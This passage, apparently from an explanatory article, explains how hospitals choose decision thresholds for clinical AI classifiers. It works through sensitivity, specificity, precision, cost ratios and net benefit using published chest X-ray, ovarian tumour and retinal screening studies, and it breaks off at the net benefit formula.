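# Choosing the decision threshold of a clinical AI classifier: lowering it, raising it or letting users set it

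## What does a decision threshold do in a clinical classifier?

A clinical classifier is a program that takes data about a patient (an X-ray, a set of blood results, a recording of heart signals) and computes a score for how strongly the data point to a particular condition. To turn scores into alerts, someone has to choose a cut-off, called the decision threshold. The program reports a positive for every score at or above the threshold and reports nothing for scores below it. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Whether a hospital should raise or lower it depends on how common the condition is and on what happens to patients after an alert or without one.

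### From image to alert

Annalise Enterprise, a chest X-ray product, shows where the threshold sits. According to its April 2025 clearance file from the US device regulator (FDA, 2025), the software fetches each X-ray from the hospital's image system and runs it through a neural network trained on more than 750,000 chest X-ray studies. The network checks for five findings, including pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall that can collapse the lung. If the software identifies a finding, it notifies the worklist, the queue of images waiting for a radiologist, and the study moves up. In a bench test on 303 positive cases, this took about 42 seconds.

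Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray a pneumothorax score of 0.32. The study moves up the queue if the threshold is 0.300 but keeps its normal place if the threshold is 0.350, even though the patient, image and network are the same. The clearance file lists both thresholds as settings that the manufacturer tested.

### The two-by-two table

Whether a threshold is any good only shows up over many patients. Take 100 invented ones, ten of whom have a pneumothorax, and count what the classifier does with them at one fixed threshold:

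| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 (true positives) | 9 (false positives) | 18 |
| No alert | 1 (false negative) | 81 (true negatives) | 82 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Reading down the columns gives two measures. Recall, which clinicians usually call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition that it does not flag, here 81 of 90, also 90%.

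Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. In the top row it is 9 of 18, so half the alerts are wrong even though recall and specificity are both 90%. Healthy patients outnumber sick ones nine to one, so wrongly flagging 10% of the 90 healthy patients produces as many alerts as correctly flagging 90% of the 10 sick ones.

The remaining two measures come from the totals. Prevalence is the share of the tested population that has the condition (10%), and the alert rate is the share of all cases that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly (18%).

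A radiologist looking at an alert cares mostly about precision, the share of alerts that are correct. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that recall and specificity depend on knowing the true diagnosis, which nobody knows yet when the alert arrives.

### One curve, many operating points

Moving the threshold changes the counts in the table without improving the classifier. The network still computes the same scores for the same X-rays, and only the line drawn through them shifts. Each threshold comes with its own recall and specificity, and the three together make an operating point. The FDA file gives five operating points for pneumothorax:

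| Threshold | Recall | Specificity | False alarms per 100 X-rays without pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 97.1% | 88.2% | 11.8 |
| 0.250 | 96.2% | 91.9% | 8.1 |
| 0.300 | 95.0% | 94.1% | 5.9 |
| 0.350 | 93.1% | 95.6% | 4.4 |
| 0.400 | 90.7% | 96.7% | 3.3 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate (1 − specificity) for every possible threshold. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that nobody gets an alert, and climbs to the top right, where everybody does. The five rows are five points on this curve. No row has both 97% recall and 97% specificity, and no threshold between them does either. To achieve both, the manufacturer would need a network that better separates the sick from the healthy.

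The area under the ROC curve summarizes the whole curve in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The area is 0.5 if the scores carry no information and 1 if they separate the two groups perfectly. For this pneumothorax detector it is 0.984, whichever row a hospital uses.

Prevalence alone does not change recall or specificity, because recall is measured only among the sick and specificity only among the healthy. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) states formally that the ROC curve keeps its shape as long as the distribution of scores within each group stays the same, however many people are in each group.

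The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds as the ROC curve, but it changes with prevalence. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, constructed an example small enough to check by hand. A balanced group has 100 people with a condition and 100 without, while a rare-disease group has the same 100 people with it and 1,900 without. In both groups, the same classifier at the same threshold flags 68 of the 100 people with the condition and 4% of those without it. That 4% is 4 people in the balanced group and 76 in the rare-disease group, so precision drops from 94.4% to 47.2%. The area under the ROC curve is 0.934 in both groups, while average precision, a common summary of the precision-recall curve, falls from 0.918 to 0.463.

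The general relation is:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Given the pneumothorax figures, precision would be about 30% at the 0.200 threshold and 59% at 0.400 if 5% of X-rays showed a pneumothorax. If half of them did, precision would be about 89% at 0.200 and 96% at 0.400.

Statisticians disagree about which curve to trust when a disease is rare. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) warn that the area under the ROC curve can mislead, because even a large number of false alarms is a small rate when divided by a very large number of healthy people. Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling the area misleading, since in their view it is meant to measure only how well a model ranks patients. They point out that the precision-recall curve leaves out the true negatives,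 who in medicine are people spared an unnecessary test or operation. Nobody disputes the arithmetic, and the disagreement matters less than it might seem for choosing a threshold, because neither curve's area describes performance at the one operating point the hospital will use. To assess that, the hospital needs the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives at its own threshold and prevalence.

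### Why 0.5 has no special standing

A score of 0.5 is the natural threshold for reporting a positive only if two conditions hold, though many people assume a classifier should use it.

One is that the score is calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the patients given a 10% risk has the condition. The ROC curve doesn't show whether a model is calibrated. For example, the ADNEX model estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the area under the ROC curve unchanged. Every woman would then have an estimated risk of 1% or less, so a threshold of 50% would flag no one. Real miscalibration is milder. In the 894 women they studied, there were 23% more malignant tumours than ADNEX predicted.

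Many products do not present their scores as probabilities, so 0.5 has no special meaning as a threshold for them. In the Annalise file, a threshold of 0.500 gives 87.6% recall and 95.5% specificity for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), but 92.6% recall and 90.9% specificity for a vertebral compression fracture. The same number is therefore a stricter setting for effusion than for fracture. All five pneumothorax settings are below 0.5.

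The other requirement is that a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, in which case it would make sense to act whenever disease was more likely than not. Van Calster and colleagues note that in medicine the two harms are almost always different and that the miss is typically worse. For ADNEX, clinicians often use a threshold of 10%. At that threshold, the model flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours in the study and 164 of the 460 benign ones. A surgeon using a 50% threshold would classify a tumour with a 40% chance of being cancer as negative.

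Using a formula to choose the threshold does not settle the matter either, because different formulas give different thresholds. *Optimizing Decision Boundaries*, a teaching page built around a laboratory classifier, compares the threshold that maximises the sum of recall and specificity with the one that maximises a correlation measure, and the two are far apart. Other developers maximise F2, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. Each formula has a built-in assumption about the relative harm of false positives and false negatives.

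### Where the alert goes, and who bears a miss

The harm from a classifier's missed finding depends on whether, and when, someone else will look at the patient's image. In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2023) reviewed 104 medical imaging AI products that the FDA cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. Triage products (59%) flag a study before a clinician reads it. Detection products (19%) mark suspicious areas while the clinician reads. Diagnosis products provide a score or category to help with the diagnosis, and some products combine detection with diagnosis. Autonomous products interpret the exam without clinician review and had only one application at the time.

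**Reordering a worklist.** Without triage software, radiologists read images in order of arrival, but with it they read the flagged ones first (*Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, 2023). The radiologist sees only whether an image is flagged, so a score just above the threshold looks the same as one near the maximum. A patient whose pneumothorax the software misses still gets a full reading, but later. Annalise Enterprise never lowers a study's priority, which is a sensible safeguard, but every study that moves ahead still delays the ones it passes. The queueing analysis in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) covers another group who can be delayed this way, patients with urgent conditions that none of the installed software looks for.

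**Prompting a reader.** The classifier marks possible findings on an image that the clinician reads anyway, so the clinician can still spot a finding it fails to mark. The patient comes to harm if the clinician overlooks the finding too, which is more likely if they take the absence of a mark as reassurance.

When software is one of two readers, the effect of a miss depends on whether the software checks a radiologist's work or replaces a second human reader. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, a program compared 25,104 X-rays with the reports that radiologists had already signed, and found a discrepancy in 5,289 of them. An outside radiologist judged that 47 of these contained a relevant missed finding, and the hospitals' own radiologists agreed on 35, mostly lung nodules, which is about 150 discrepancies for each confirmed miss. If the program overlooks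 something in this arrangement, the patient is no worse off than with one radiologist. In European breast screening programmes, however, two people read every mammogram. If software replaces one of them and misses a cancer, only one person is left who might see it.

When software rules patients out without a human read, no one checks its result, so a missed case may go undetected until the patient develops symptoms or has the next screening. According to Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, the Berlin company Vara has obtained European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist still reads every other mammogram.

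Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, measured how much the threshold matters when software is used to identify normal chest X-rays. They ran a commercial product on 1,670 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. The product scores ten abnormalities from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted an X-ray as normal if its highest score was low enough. At the vendor's default threshold, the software passed 753 X-rays as normal, 28 of which had urgent findings. At a stricter threshold, it passed 314, four of which had urgent findings, including a mass at the root of the lung that a CT scan confirmed. The reduction in radiologists' workload fell from 36% to 15%. The vendor had designed the default for finding abnormalities, not for confirming their absence, which is a good reason not to carry a threshold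 over from one use to another.

Published figures on this use need careful reading. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies in which the share of X-rays sorted without a radiologist ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. It lists 53% for the Dutch study, but that is the share of normal X-rays that the software recognised at the stricter setting. The software passed only 18.8% of all the X-rays analysed.

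### Who sets the threshold

The developer usually makes the first choice, by shipping a default threshold or a short menu of tested settings. A hospital or screening programme may then pick from the menu or ask for a stricter setting, as the Dutch researchers did for their own purposes. There is also a real argument for involving the individual clinician, because the harm of each error varies with the patient, the health system and even the clinician. Van Calster and colleagues describe discussions about ADNEX in which the thresholds that clinicians from several countries considered reasonable ranged from 5% to 40%.

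Clinicians may also end up setting a threshold themselves, even if nobody formally assigned them that task. A triage product that delivers a flag has already applied a threshold before the radiologist sees the result, but a product that displays a score leaves the radiologist to choose one. Two radiologists can then apply different thresholds to the same 30% score.

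## What is gained and lost when the threshold is lowered or raised?

Recall and specificity are hard to weigh against each other, because one is a percentage of the sick and the other a percentage of a much larger group of healthy people. Counting patients makes the trade-off easier to see. The FDA file on Annalise Enterprise lists five settings for pneumothorax. If a hospital ran the software on 10,000 chest X-rays and 3% of them showed a pneumothorax (a rate assumed for this example, not taken from the file), there would be 300 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 9,700 without.

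| Threshold | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Alert rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 291 | 9 | 1,145 | 14.4% | 20% |
| 0.250 | 289 | 11 | 786 | 10.7% | 27% |
| 0.300 | 285 | 15 | 572 | 8.6% | 33% |
| 0.350 | 279 | 21 | 427 | 7.1% | 40% |
| 0.400 | 272 | 28 | 320 | 5.9% | 46% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.400 to 0.200 finds about 19 more pneumothoraces and produces about 825 more false alarms, or 43 for each extra case. The share of flagged X-rays that show a pneumothorax falls from nearly half to a fifth.

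For this product, 43 false alarms per extra pneumothorax flagged may be acceptable. Radiologists read all 10,000 X-rays at any setting, so a false alarm only changes the order in which they read them. If the same alert sent the patient for a CT scan, 43 unnecessary scans per extra pneumothorax would be much harder to defend.

### Each extra case costs more than the last

The average of 43 is a poor guide to any particular change of threshold, because the cost rises steeply along the way:

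| Change in threshold | Extra cases found | Extra false alarms | Extra false alarms per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.400 to 0.350 | 7.2 | 107 | 15 |
| 0.350 to 0.300 | 5.7 | 146 | 26 |
| 0.300 to 0.250 | 3.6 | 213 | 59 |
| 0.250 to 0.200 | 2.7 | 359 | 133 |

Obvious pneumothoraces score high, so the software flags them at every setting. The ones it still misses at 0.250 have the same scores as many healthy patients, so catching them means flagging those patients too. A hospital considering a move from 0.400 to 0.350 should ask whether finding one more pneumothorax is worth 15 false alarms. A hospital with the same product and patients that is already at 0.250 would have to accept more false alarms than that for each extra pneumothorax it found by going lower.

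The cost of a step has two parts:

extra false alarms per extra case = (fall in specificity / rise in recall) × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence

The first part comes from the manufacturer's test and the second from the hospital's own patients. Lowering the threshold over the whole range reduces specificity by 8.5 percentage points and raises recall by 6.4. At 3% prevalence, this produces 43 false alarms for each extra case found. The figure would be 12 if 10% of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, and 131 if 1% did.

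The last row of the table is also the least certain. Annalise reused test data from earlier submissions, and Innolitics' *AI/ML, Software as a Medical Device, Real-World Evidence*, a compilation of FDA submissions, lists the original pneumothorax set as 413 X-rays with the condition and 536 without. In a set of that size, the difference in recall between the thresholds of 0.250 and 0.200 is about four X-rays. If it had been two, the estimate would have been around 270 false alarms per extra case, and if it had been six, around 90.

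The same rise appears in larger counts. *Development and temporal validation of a calibrated machine learning model* (2026) describes a program that uses routine clinical data to estimate the risk that a hospital patient's blood culture will be positive, a sign of possible bloodstream infection. The researchers tested it on 11,898 records from 2024, of which 894 had a positive culture. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 15% found 105 more positive cultures, with 4.9 more false alarms for each one. That ratio rose to 6.7 when the threshold was lowered from 15% to 10%, and to 9.2 from 10% to 7.5%. Lowering it from 7.5% to 5% found 71 more positive cultures, with 14.6 more false alarms for each.

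The study's number needed to flag at the 5% threshold is 7, meaning that the program flags seven records for every positive culture it finds. That figure is an average over all the flagged records, including the easy ones that a 20% threshold would also have caught. Among the records that only the 5% threshold flags, it takes nearly 16 to find one positive culture, more than twice the average. The average therefore understates how many extra records are flagged for each additional positive culture when the threshold is lowered to 5%.

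### Defaults that are too high or too low

Since the cost is low at first and climbs later, a lot depends on where a product starts. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, found defaults that were apparently wrong in both directions. They studied a chest X-ray program that was not yet on the market, using three groups of images:

- An enriched set of 563 X-rays from an emergency department, chosen to contain plenty of disease. Six radiologists and radiology residents read each one, and the researchers used these readings to estimate recall at every threshold.
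- All 15,786 upright chest X-rays that a Munich university hospital took in 2018. Nobody re-read these for the study. The researchers ran the program on them to see how many it would flag, which doesn't require knowing the diagnosis.
- A random 400 of the routine X-rays, half from inpatients and half from outpatients. One further radiologist re-read these, so that the researchers could compare the old and new thresholds on ordinary patients.

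The next table gives results for pleural effusion, consolidation (a dense patch of lung that suggests pneumonia) and nodules. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of patients in the re-read sample, while the alert rates come from all the routine X-rays. Each arrow goes from the default threshold to the new one the researchers calculated for that group of patients.

| Finding and patients | Cases among 200 | Cases found | False alarms | Alert rate |
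|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, outpatients | 47 | 22 → 41 | 3 → 47 | 10.6% → 44.0% |
| Effusion, inpatients | 93 | 71 → 87 | 12 → 36 | 40.6% → 59.1% |
| Consolidation, outpatients | 47 | 25 → 46 | 20 → 108 | 18.2% → 69.9% |
| Consolidation, inpatients | 58 | 34 → 48 | 21 → 59 | 33.8% → 56.8% |
| Nodules, outpatients | 16 | 13 → 15 | 41 → 124 | 26.9% → 65.4% |
| Nodules, inpatients | 11 | 10 → 10 | 60 → 34 | 38.7% → 22.0% |

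At the default threshold of 0.145, the classifier missed more than half of the effusions in outpatients but raised almost no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.009 increased recall from 46.8% to 87.2% and cut specificity from 98.0% to 69.3%. This detected 19 more effusions, with 2.3 extra false alarms for each one. That is far fewer than in the pneumothorax example, partly because nearly a quarter of these outpatients had an effusion.

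For nodules in inpatients, the default threshold was too low. Raising it from 0.089 to 0.186 removed 26 of the 60 false alarms, and the program still found 10 of the 11 nodules. Accuracy, the share of all X-rays that the program classifies correctly, rose from 69.5% to 82.5%. However, ten detected nodules are too few to rule out that the higher threshold misses up to about a quarter of the nodules found at the default. Among outpatients, the program found 11 of 16 nodules at the higher threshold instead of 13, and gave 18 fewer false alarms.

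Accuracy is also a bad way to compare thresholds, because it treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Lowering the effusion threshold reduced accuracy for outpatients from 86.0% to 73.5%, although the program found 19 more people with fluid around the lung. A program that never flagged any inpatient for a nodule would have been 94.5% accurate, more accurate than the real program at either threshold.

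### A rule for when to stop lowering

Rudolph and colleagues chose the new thresholds by lowering each one until a further percentage point of recall added more than one percentage point to the alert rate. Among 1,000 outpatients, 235 of whom have an effusion, one point of recall is 2.35 effusions, and one point of alert rate is ten X-rays. At the stopping point, the next ten alerts therefore contain 2.35 effusions on average, as many as ten X-rays picked at random.

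This is a good reason never to set the threshold lower. Below that point, the additional X-rays the program flags are less likely to show an effusion than an X-ray nobody has looked at. Rudolph and colleagues therefore describe the result as an upper limit on how sensitive the program should be, and suggest that a department could choose a setting between the default and the limit.

As a way to choose the threshold itself, the rule is much weaker. The alert rate is made up of two groups:

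alert rate = recall × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)

If lowering the threshold slightly raises recall and the alert rate by the same number of percentage points, the false alarm rate rises by that number too, whatever the prevalence. The threshold where this happens maximizes Youden's index (recall + specificity − 1), which statisticians have long used. The new rule would therefore pick the same threshold as the old one if the program behaved identically on the enriched and the routine X-rays. The two rules disagreed for several findings, largely because of differences between the two sets of images.

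The rule also fixes how many false alarms a department accepts for each extra case found, though nobody has chosen that number. At the stopping point it equals (1 − prevalence) / prevalence, which is 3.3 for effusions in outpatients, 11.5 for nodules and 39 for pneumothorax, which only 2.5% of the re-read outpatients had. The rule therefore allows more false alarms for rarer conditions, regardless of how dangerous a miss is. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, criticized Youden's index for the same reason, doubting that costs that shift with prevalence could represent what a decision maker wants.

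On the re-read X-rays, the rule worked for outpatient effusions, where recall rose by 40 points and the alert rate by 33, but not for outpatient nodules, where recall rose by 12.5 points and the alert rate by 38.5. That is about three points of alerts for every point of recall, when the rule was supposed to stop at one. At that setting, the program would flag 65% of outpatients for nodules, which 8% of them have. The rule uses recall measured on the emergency department images, and that recall may not have carried over to routine patients. With 16 nodules in the sample, chance could also explain the result. For pneumothorax, the program found four of the five outpatient cases at both thresholds, while false alarms rose from 7 to 50 at the lower one. Five cases are too few to show whether the lower setting helps.

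The more serious problem is how the study defined disease. For the main analysis, the researchers treated an enriched X-ray as positive if the reader gave it any rating above "no suspicion", even "unlikely". The single radiologist who re-read the 400 routine X-rays was told to pick out those that a sensitised algorithm should flag. Both choices favour low thresholds, because counting faint and doubtful findings as disease increases the number of "cases" that the default threshold misses. A stricter reader would probably have classed some of the 19 extra effusions as false alarms.

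Three of the authors work for the manufacturer, Siemens Healthineers, and supplied the program's results. The company also funds research in the radiology department. It has no obvious interest in favouring a lower threshold over its own default, but it might benefit from the conclusion that adjustable thresholds are a valuable feature.

The finding that the default threshold for effusion was too high for a sensitive reading of outpatient X-rays still looks sound, because the confidence intervals for recall are far apart (32.5–61.1% at the default and 77.7–96.8% at the lower threshold). The exact value of 0.009 is much less reliable.

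### What happens after the alert

The same number of false alarms can be a trivial burden or an unmanageable one, depending on the follow-up each one triggers. Finding an extra case helps only to the extent that it leads to earlier or better care.

With a triage product, the gain is an earlier reading. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* uses a queueing analysis to show that this gain is largest in busy, short-staffed departments. If radiologists already read every X-ray within minutes, a lower threshold can save little time. False alarms also reduce the benefit. In the pneumothorax example, one X-ray in seven moves up the queue at a threshold of 0.200, compared with one in seventeen at 0.400, and each flagged X-ray gains less time when many others are flagged. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* warns that a hospital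 will not notice the delays to other patients if it measures waiting times only for those with the targeted condition.

Reading flagged X-rays sooner does not always make a meaningful difference. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial on X-rays requested by UK primary care. Prioritisation had no significant impact on the lung cancer pathway, and they recommend against using it there. A lower threshold would have moved more X-rays up the same queue, and there is little reason to think that would have helped. The software was useful as a second check on radiology reports, a benefit that does not depend on reading order. It disagreed with the report on 28,261 X-rays, and expert review found something that needed action in 6,750 of them.

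In Singapore, a public primary care clinic uses the threshold to decide which patients can get an answer before a radiologist has reported on their X-ray. If the software, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, does not flag an X-ray, the clinic's doctor may review it and act at once, and the radiologist's report follows by the next day. If the software flags the X-ray, a radiologist reports on it the same day, and the doctor usually waits for that report. A miss can therefore leave a patient at home untreated until the report arrives, while a false alarm usually makes a healthy patient wait for the radiologist.

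In *How threshold customisation affects the performance of a multiclass X-ray AI model*, Sim, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared thresholds on 816 X-rays before the launch. Lowering the threshold from the default of 0.15 to 0.10 raised recall from 87.3% to 93.2%. It also raised the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged X-rays that are normal, from 87.0% to 91.3%. Specificity at 0.10 was 71.7%. The team considered this trade-off acceptable for a workflow meant above all to avoid misses.

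The published percentages imply that about half of the test X-rays were abnormal and that specificity at the default threshold was about 85%. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 therefore found about 24 more abnormal X-rays and added about 55 false alarms, a little over two for each extra abnormal X-ray found. It also cut the share of all X-rays that the software correctly passed as normal from about 42% to 36%. Sim and colleagues used this share to estimate the potential operational benefit, so the lower threshold improved safety but reduced the efficiency gain that the project was meant to deliver.

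In practice, even fewer X-rays went through the quick route. Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) report in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* that the software flagged 69.8% of 587 X-rays between May and July 2025, against roughly 61% in the test set, and that some doctors thought it overcalled. The conference summary National Healthcare Group's *Reducing Time to Clinical Decision (TCD) after Chest X-Ray in NHGP* (2025) reports time savings of 21.7 minutes for normal X-rays and 5.6 minutes for abnormal ones. So patients with unflagged X-rays gain most, and a lower threshold shrinks that group. The summary also reports a negative predictive value of 87.1% in live use, which means that about one in eight unflagged X-rays was abnormal. The number of patients called back did not increase, and a radiologist still reads every X-ray.

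A low threshold is more acceptable when a person can quickly cancel a false alarm. Baek, Oh and colleagues tested such an arrangement on 6,904 retinal photographs from a Seoul hospital (*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, 2026). Normally two specialists read each photograph and a third settles disagreements. In the tested arrangement, the software replaces one of the first two, and a second specialist reads the photograph only if the software and the first specialist disagree. This took 1.02 to 1.11 human readings per photograph instead of 2.00 to 2.10.

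The researchers then compared two thresholds, which had given 95% and 99.5% recall in earlier validation data. For age-related macular degeneration, the lower threshold raised the recall of the whole arrangement from 85.4% to 94.0% with one pair of specialists, and from 92.1% to 97.3% with another. Specificity fell from about 99% to 97%. That is roughly two to three extra false alarms for each extra case found, in a group where 14% had the disease. The second specialist had to look at 10 to 17 photographs in every hundred instead of 4 to 7. For retinal vein occlusion, a blockage that specialists almost always agree about, the lower threshold raised recall by less than one percentage point.

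When two specialists and the software decided by majority vote, the specialists corrected the software's false alarms much more reliably than its misses. At the main setting, which aimed for 99% recall, the software raised 358 false alarms for macular degeneration, and the specialists overturned between 64% and 94% of them, depending on who was reading. They corrected between 3% and 30% of its 67 misses. Correcting a miss requires both specialists to see the disease, and a photograph that the software misreads is often difficult for people as well. This favours a low threshold in a double-reading service, because the specialists are good at removing the false alarms that a low threshold creates.

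However, the researchers reconstructed the arrangement from readings the specialists made without seeing the software's output, so we don't know how specialists would have responded to a stream of alerts. Two of the four authors also work for the software's maker, VUNO. The setting meant to give 99% recall reached only 92.9% for macular degeneration and 93.1% for diabetic retinopathy, perhaps because the patients and cameras differed from those in the development data. A hospital that relied on the 99% figure would have missed about seven times as many cases of these diseases as it expected.

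Sometimes the limit is simply how many people the staff can see. *Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment from Routinely Collected Physical, Functional and Psychosocial Measures* (2026) tested a model for picking out older people at municipal check-ups in Akita, Japan, who might need a 20-minute cognitive assessment. At the default threshold it missed 166 of the 227 people with impairment, despite an accuracy of 75.2%. The study works out what two lower thresholds would mean for a check-up with 800 attendees:

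| Threshold | Referrals | Staff hours | Cases found | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Youden's index | about 310 | about 103 | 137 | 90 |
| 90% recall | about 600 | about 200 | 203 | 24 |

The lower threshold finds 66 more people, each taking about an hour and a half of staff time, which seems reasonable for a diagnosis, but most of the towns can manage only 300 to 350 assessments per round. With the lower threshold, they would run out of appointments a little over halfway through the list, and who got assessed would depend on how they ordered it. The study concludes that only the higher threshold fits the towns' capacity, and that missing 40% of cases is acceptable only if the check-up happens every year, so that later rounds can catch people missed earlier.

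## How can the costs of a miss and a false alarm set the threshold?

The worse a miss is compared with a false alarm, the more false alarms a hospital should accept to find one more case. The cost ratio is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed case. "Cost" here includes any kind of harm, such as a delayed diagnosis or a needless operation, as well as money. If the classifier's scores are calibrated probabilities, a hospital can calculate the threshold from the cost ratio with a few lines of algebra.

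### From cost ratio to threshold

Suppose a patient has the disease with probability p. A false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs R units, so R is the cost ratio. If the classifier flags the patient, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is 1 − p. If it doesn't, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p × R. Flagging is cheaper when p × R is greater than 1 − p, which happens when p is above 1/(1 + R). So:

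threshold = 1 / (1 + cost ratio)

If a miss is as bad as one false alarm, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is as bad as 9 false alarms, the threshold is 10%, and if it is as bad as 99, the threshold is 1%. Prevalence does not appear in the formula because it has already affected p. When a disease is rare, fewer patients reach a probability of 10%, but 10% is still the right threshold if a miss is as bad as 9 false alarms.

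The formula can also show what relative harm a threshold implies, which is useful when people disagree about the threshold. Clinicians gave Van Calster and colleagues thresholds ranging from 5% to 40% for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. A surgeon who uses 5% accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer operated on, while one who uses 40% accepts up to 1.5. Their judgements of the relative harm of the two errors differ more than twelvefold.

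The rule goes back to a 1975 article by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. It addressed the problem of a doctor who is unsure whether a patient has an illness and must decide whether to give a treatment that helps the ill but can harm anyone (Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the derivation. The benefit B is how much better off treatment leaves an ill patient, and the harm H is how much worse off it leaves a healthy one. The doctor should treat when the probability of illness is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B/H is the cost ratio.

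In the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine* as Pauker and Kassirer's paper on treatment, McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) applied decision theory to the cut-offs of diagnostic tests. They noted that the best cut-off depends on whether the physician is concerned with health costs or financial ones. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the option of ordering another test before deciding, which produces two thresholds instead of one.

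### Correct decisions have costs too

The simple formula charges only for errors. In practice, some patients die even though a doctor finds their cancer in time, and treatment itself does harm. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, give a version with a cost for each of the four outcomes:

threshold = (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP + C_FN − C_TP − C_TN)

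Their example is ADNEX again. Each cost is an estimate of the percentage of women who die or become severely ill:

| Outcome | Cost | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| True positive (C_TP) | 15 | Harm from the cancer and its treatment despite detection |
| False positive (C_FP) | 5 | Surgical complications in a woman with a benign tumour |
| False negative (C_FN) | 95 | Harm from a delayed diagnosis and from treatment outside a specialist unit |
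| True negative (C_TN) | 0 | An ultrasound scan |

The threshold is 5 / (5 + 95 − 15), or about 6%. The 15 is subtracted because 15 of those 95 women would have come to severe harm even if the model had flagged them, so a miss adds 80. The cost ratio is therefore 80 / 5, or 16. Dividing 95 by 5 would overstate it as 19.

Wynants and colleagues also report ADNEX's recall and specificity at several thresholds, in a dataset where 41% of the tumours were malignant. With their costs, it is possible to work out how many women in 1,000 would suffer severe harm that a perfect classifier would have prevented:

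| Threshold | Cancers missed | Benign tumours flagged | Women with preventable severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8 | 230 | 18 |
| 10% | 12 | 177 | 19 |
| 31% | 49 | 89 | 44 |
| 50% | 98 | 59 | 82 |
| Flag everyone | 0 | 590 | 30 |

The 31% threshold classifies the most women correctly, but it does more harm than ignoring the model and giving every woman the more extensive surgery. The choice between 6% and 10% hardly matters, which is reassuring because the cost of 95 is a rough estimate. If detecting cancer saved only 40 in 100 women from severe harm, instead of 80, the formula would give a threshold of 11%.

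### When the score is not a probability

The formula doesn't work directly on the pneumothorax detector, because the FDA file doesn't describe the detector's scores as calibrated probabilities. At a cost ratio of 50, the formula gives a threshold of 0.02, far below the lowest setting the manufacturer tested.

A hospital can still use the cost ratio by counting errors. For each setting, it multiplies the missed cases by the cost ratio and adds the false alarms. For the same 10,000 X-rays, 300 of them with a pneumothorax, the totals are as follows, with the cheapest setting in each column in bold:

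| Threshold | Miss = 10 false alarms | Miss = 50 false alarms | Miss = 100 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 1,232 | 1,580 | 2,015 |
| 0.250 | 900 | 1,356 | **1,926** |
| 0.300 | 722 | **1,322** | 2,072 |
| 0.350 | 634 | 1,462 | 2,497 |
| 0.400 | **599** | 1,715 | 3,110 |

Lowering the threshold a step is worthwhile only if it adds fewer false alarms per extra case caught than the cost ratio. As calculated in the previous section, the step down to 0.300 adds 26 false alarms per extra case and the step down to 0.250 adds 59, so a hospital that considers a miss as bad as 50 false alarms should stop at 0.300.

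The formula gives the same threshold as the count once the scores are converted into probabilities. At a prevalence of 3%, about 3.8% of X-rays that score between 0.300 and 0.350 show a pneumothorax, as do about 1.7% of those that score between 0.250 and 0.300. The formula's 2% falls between these percentages, so the threshold is 0.300.

### Net benefit

A cost ratio also makes it possible to ask whether a classifier is worth using at all. Net benefit counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, after scaling the false positives down by the cost ratio:

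net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × threshold / (1 − threshold)

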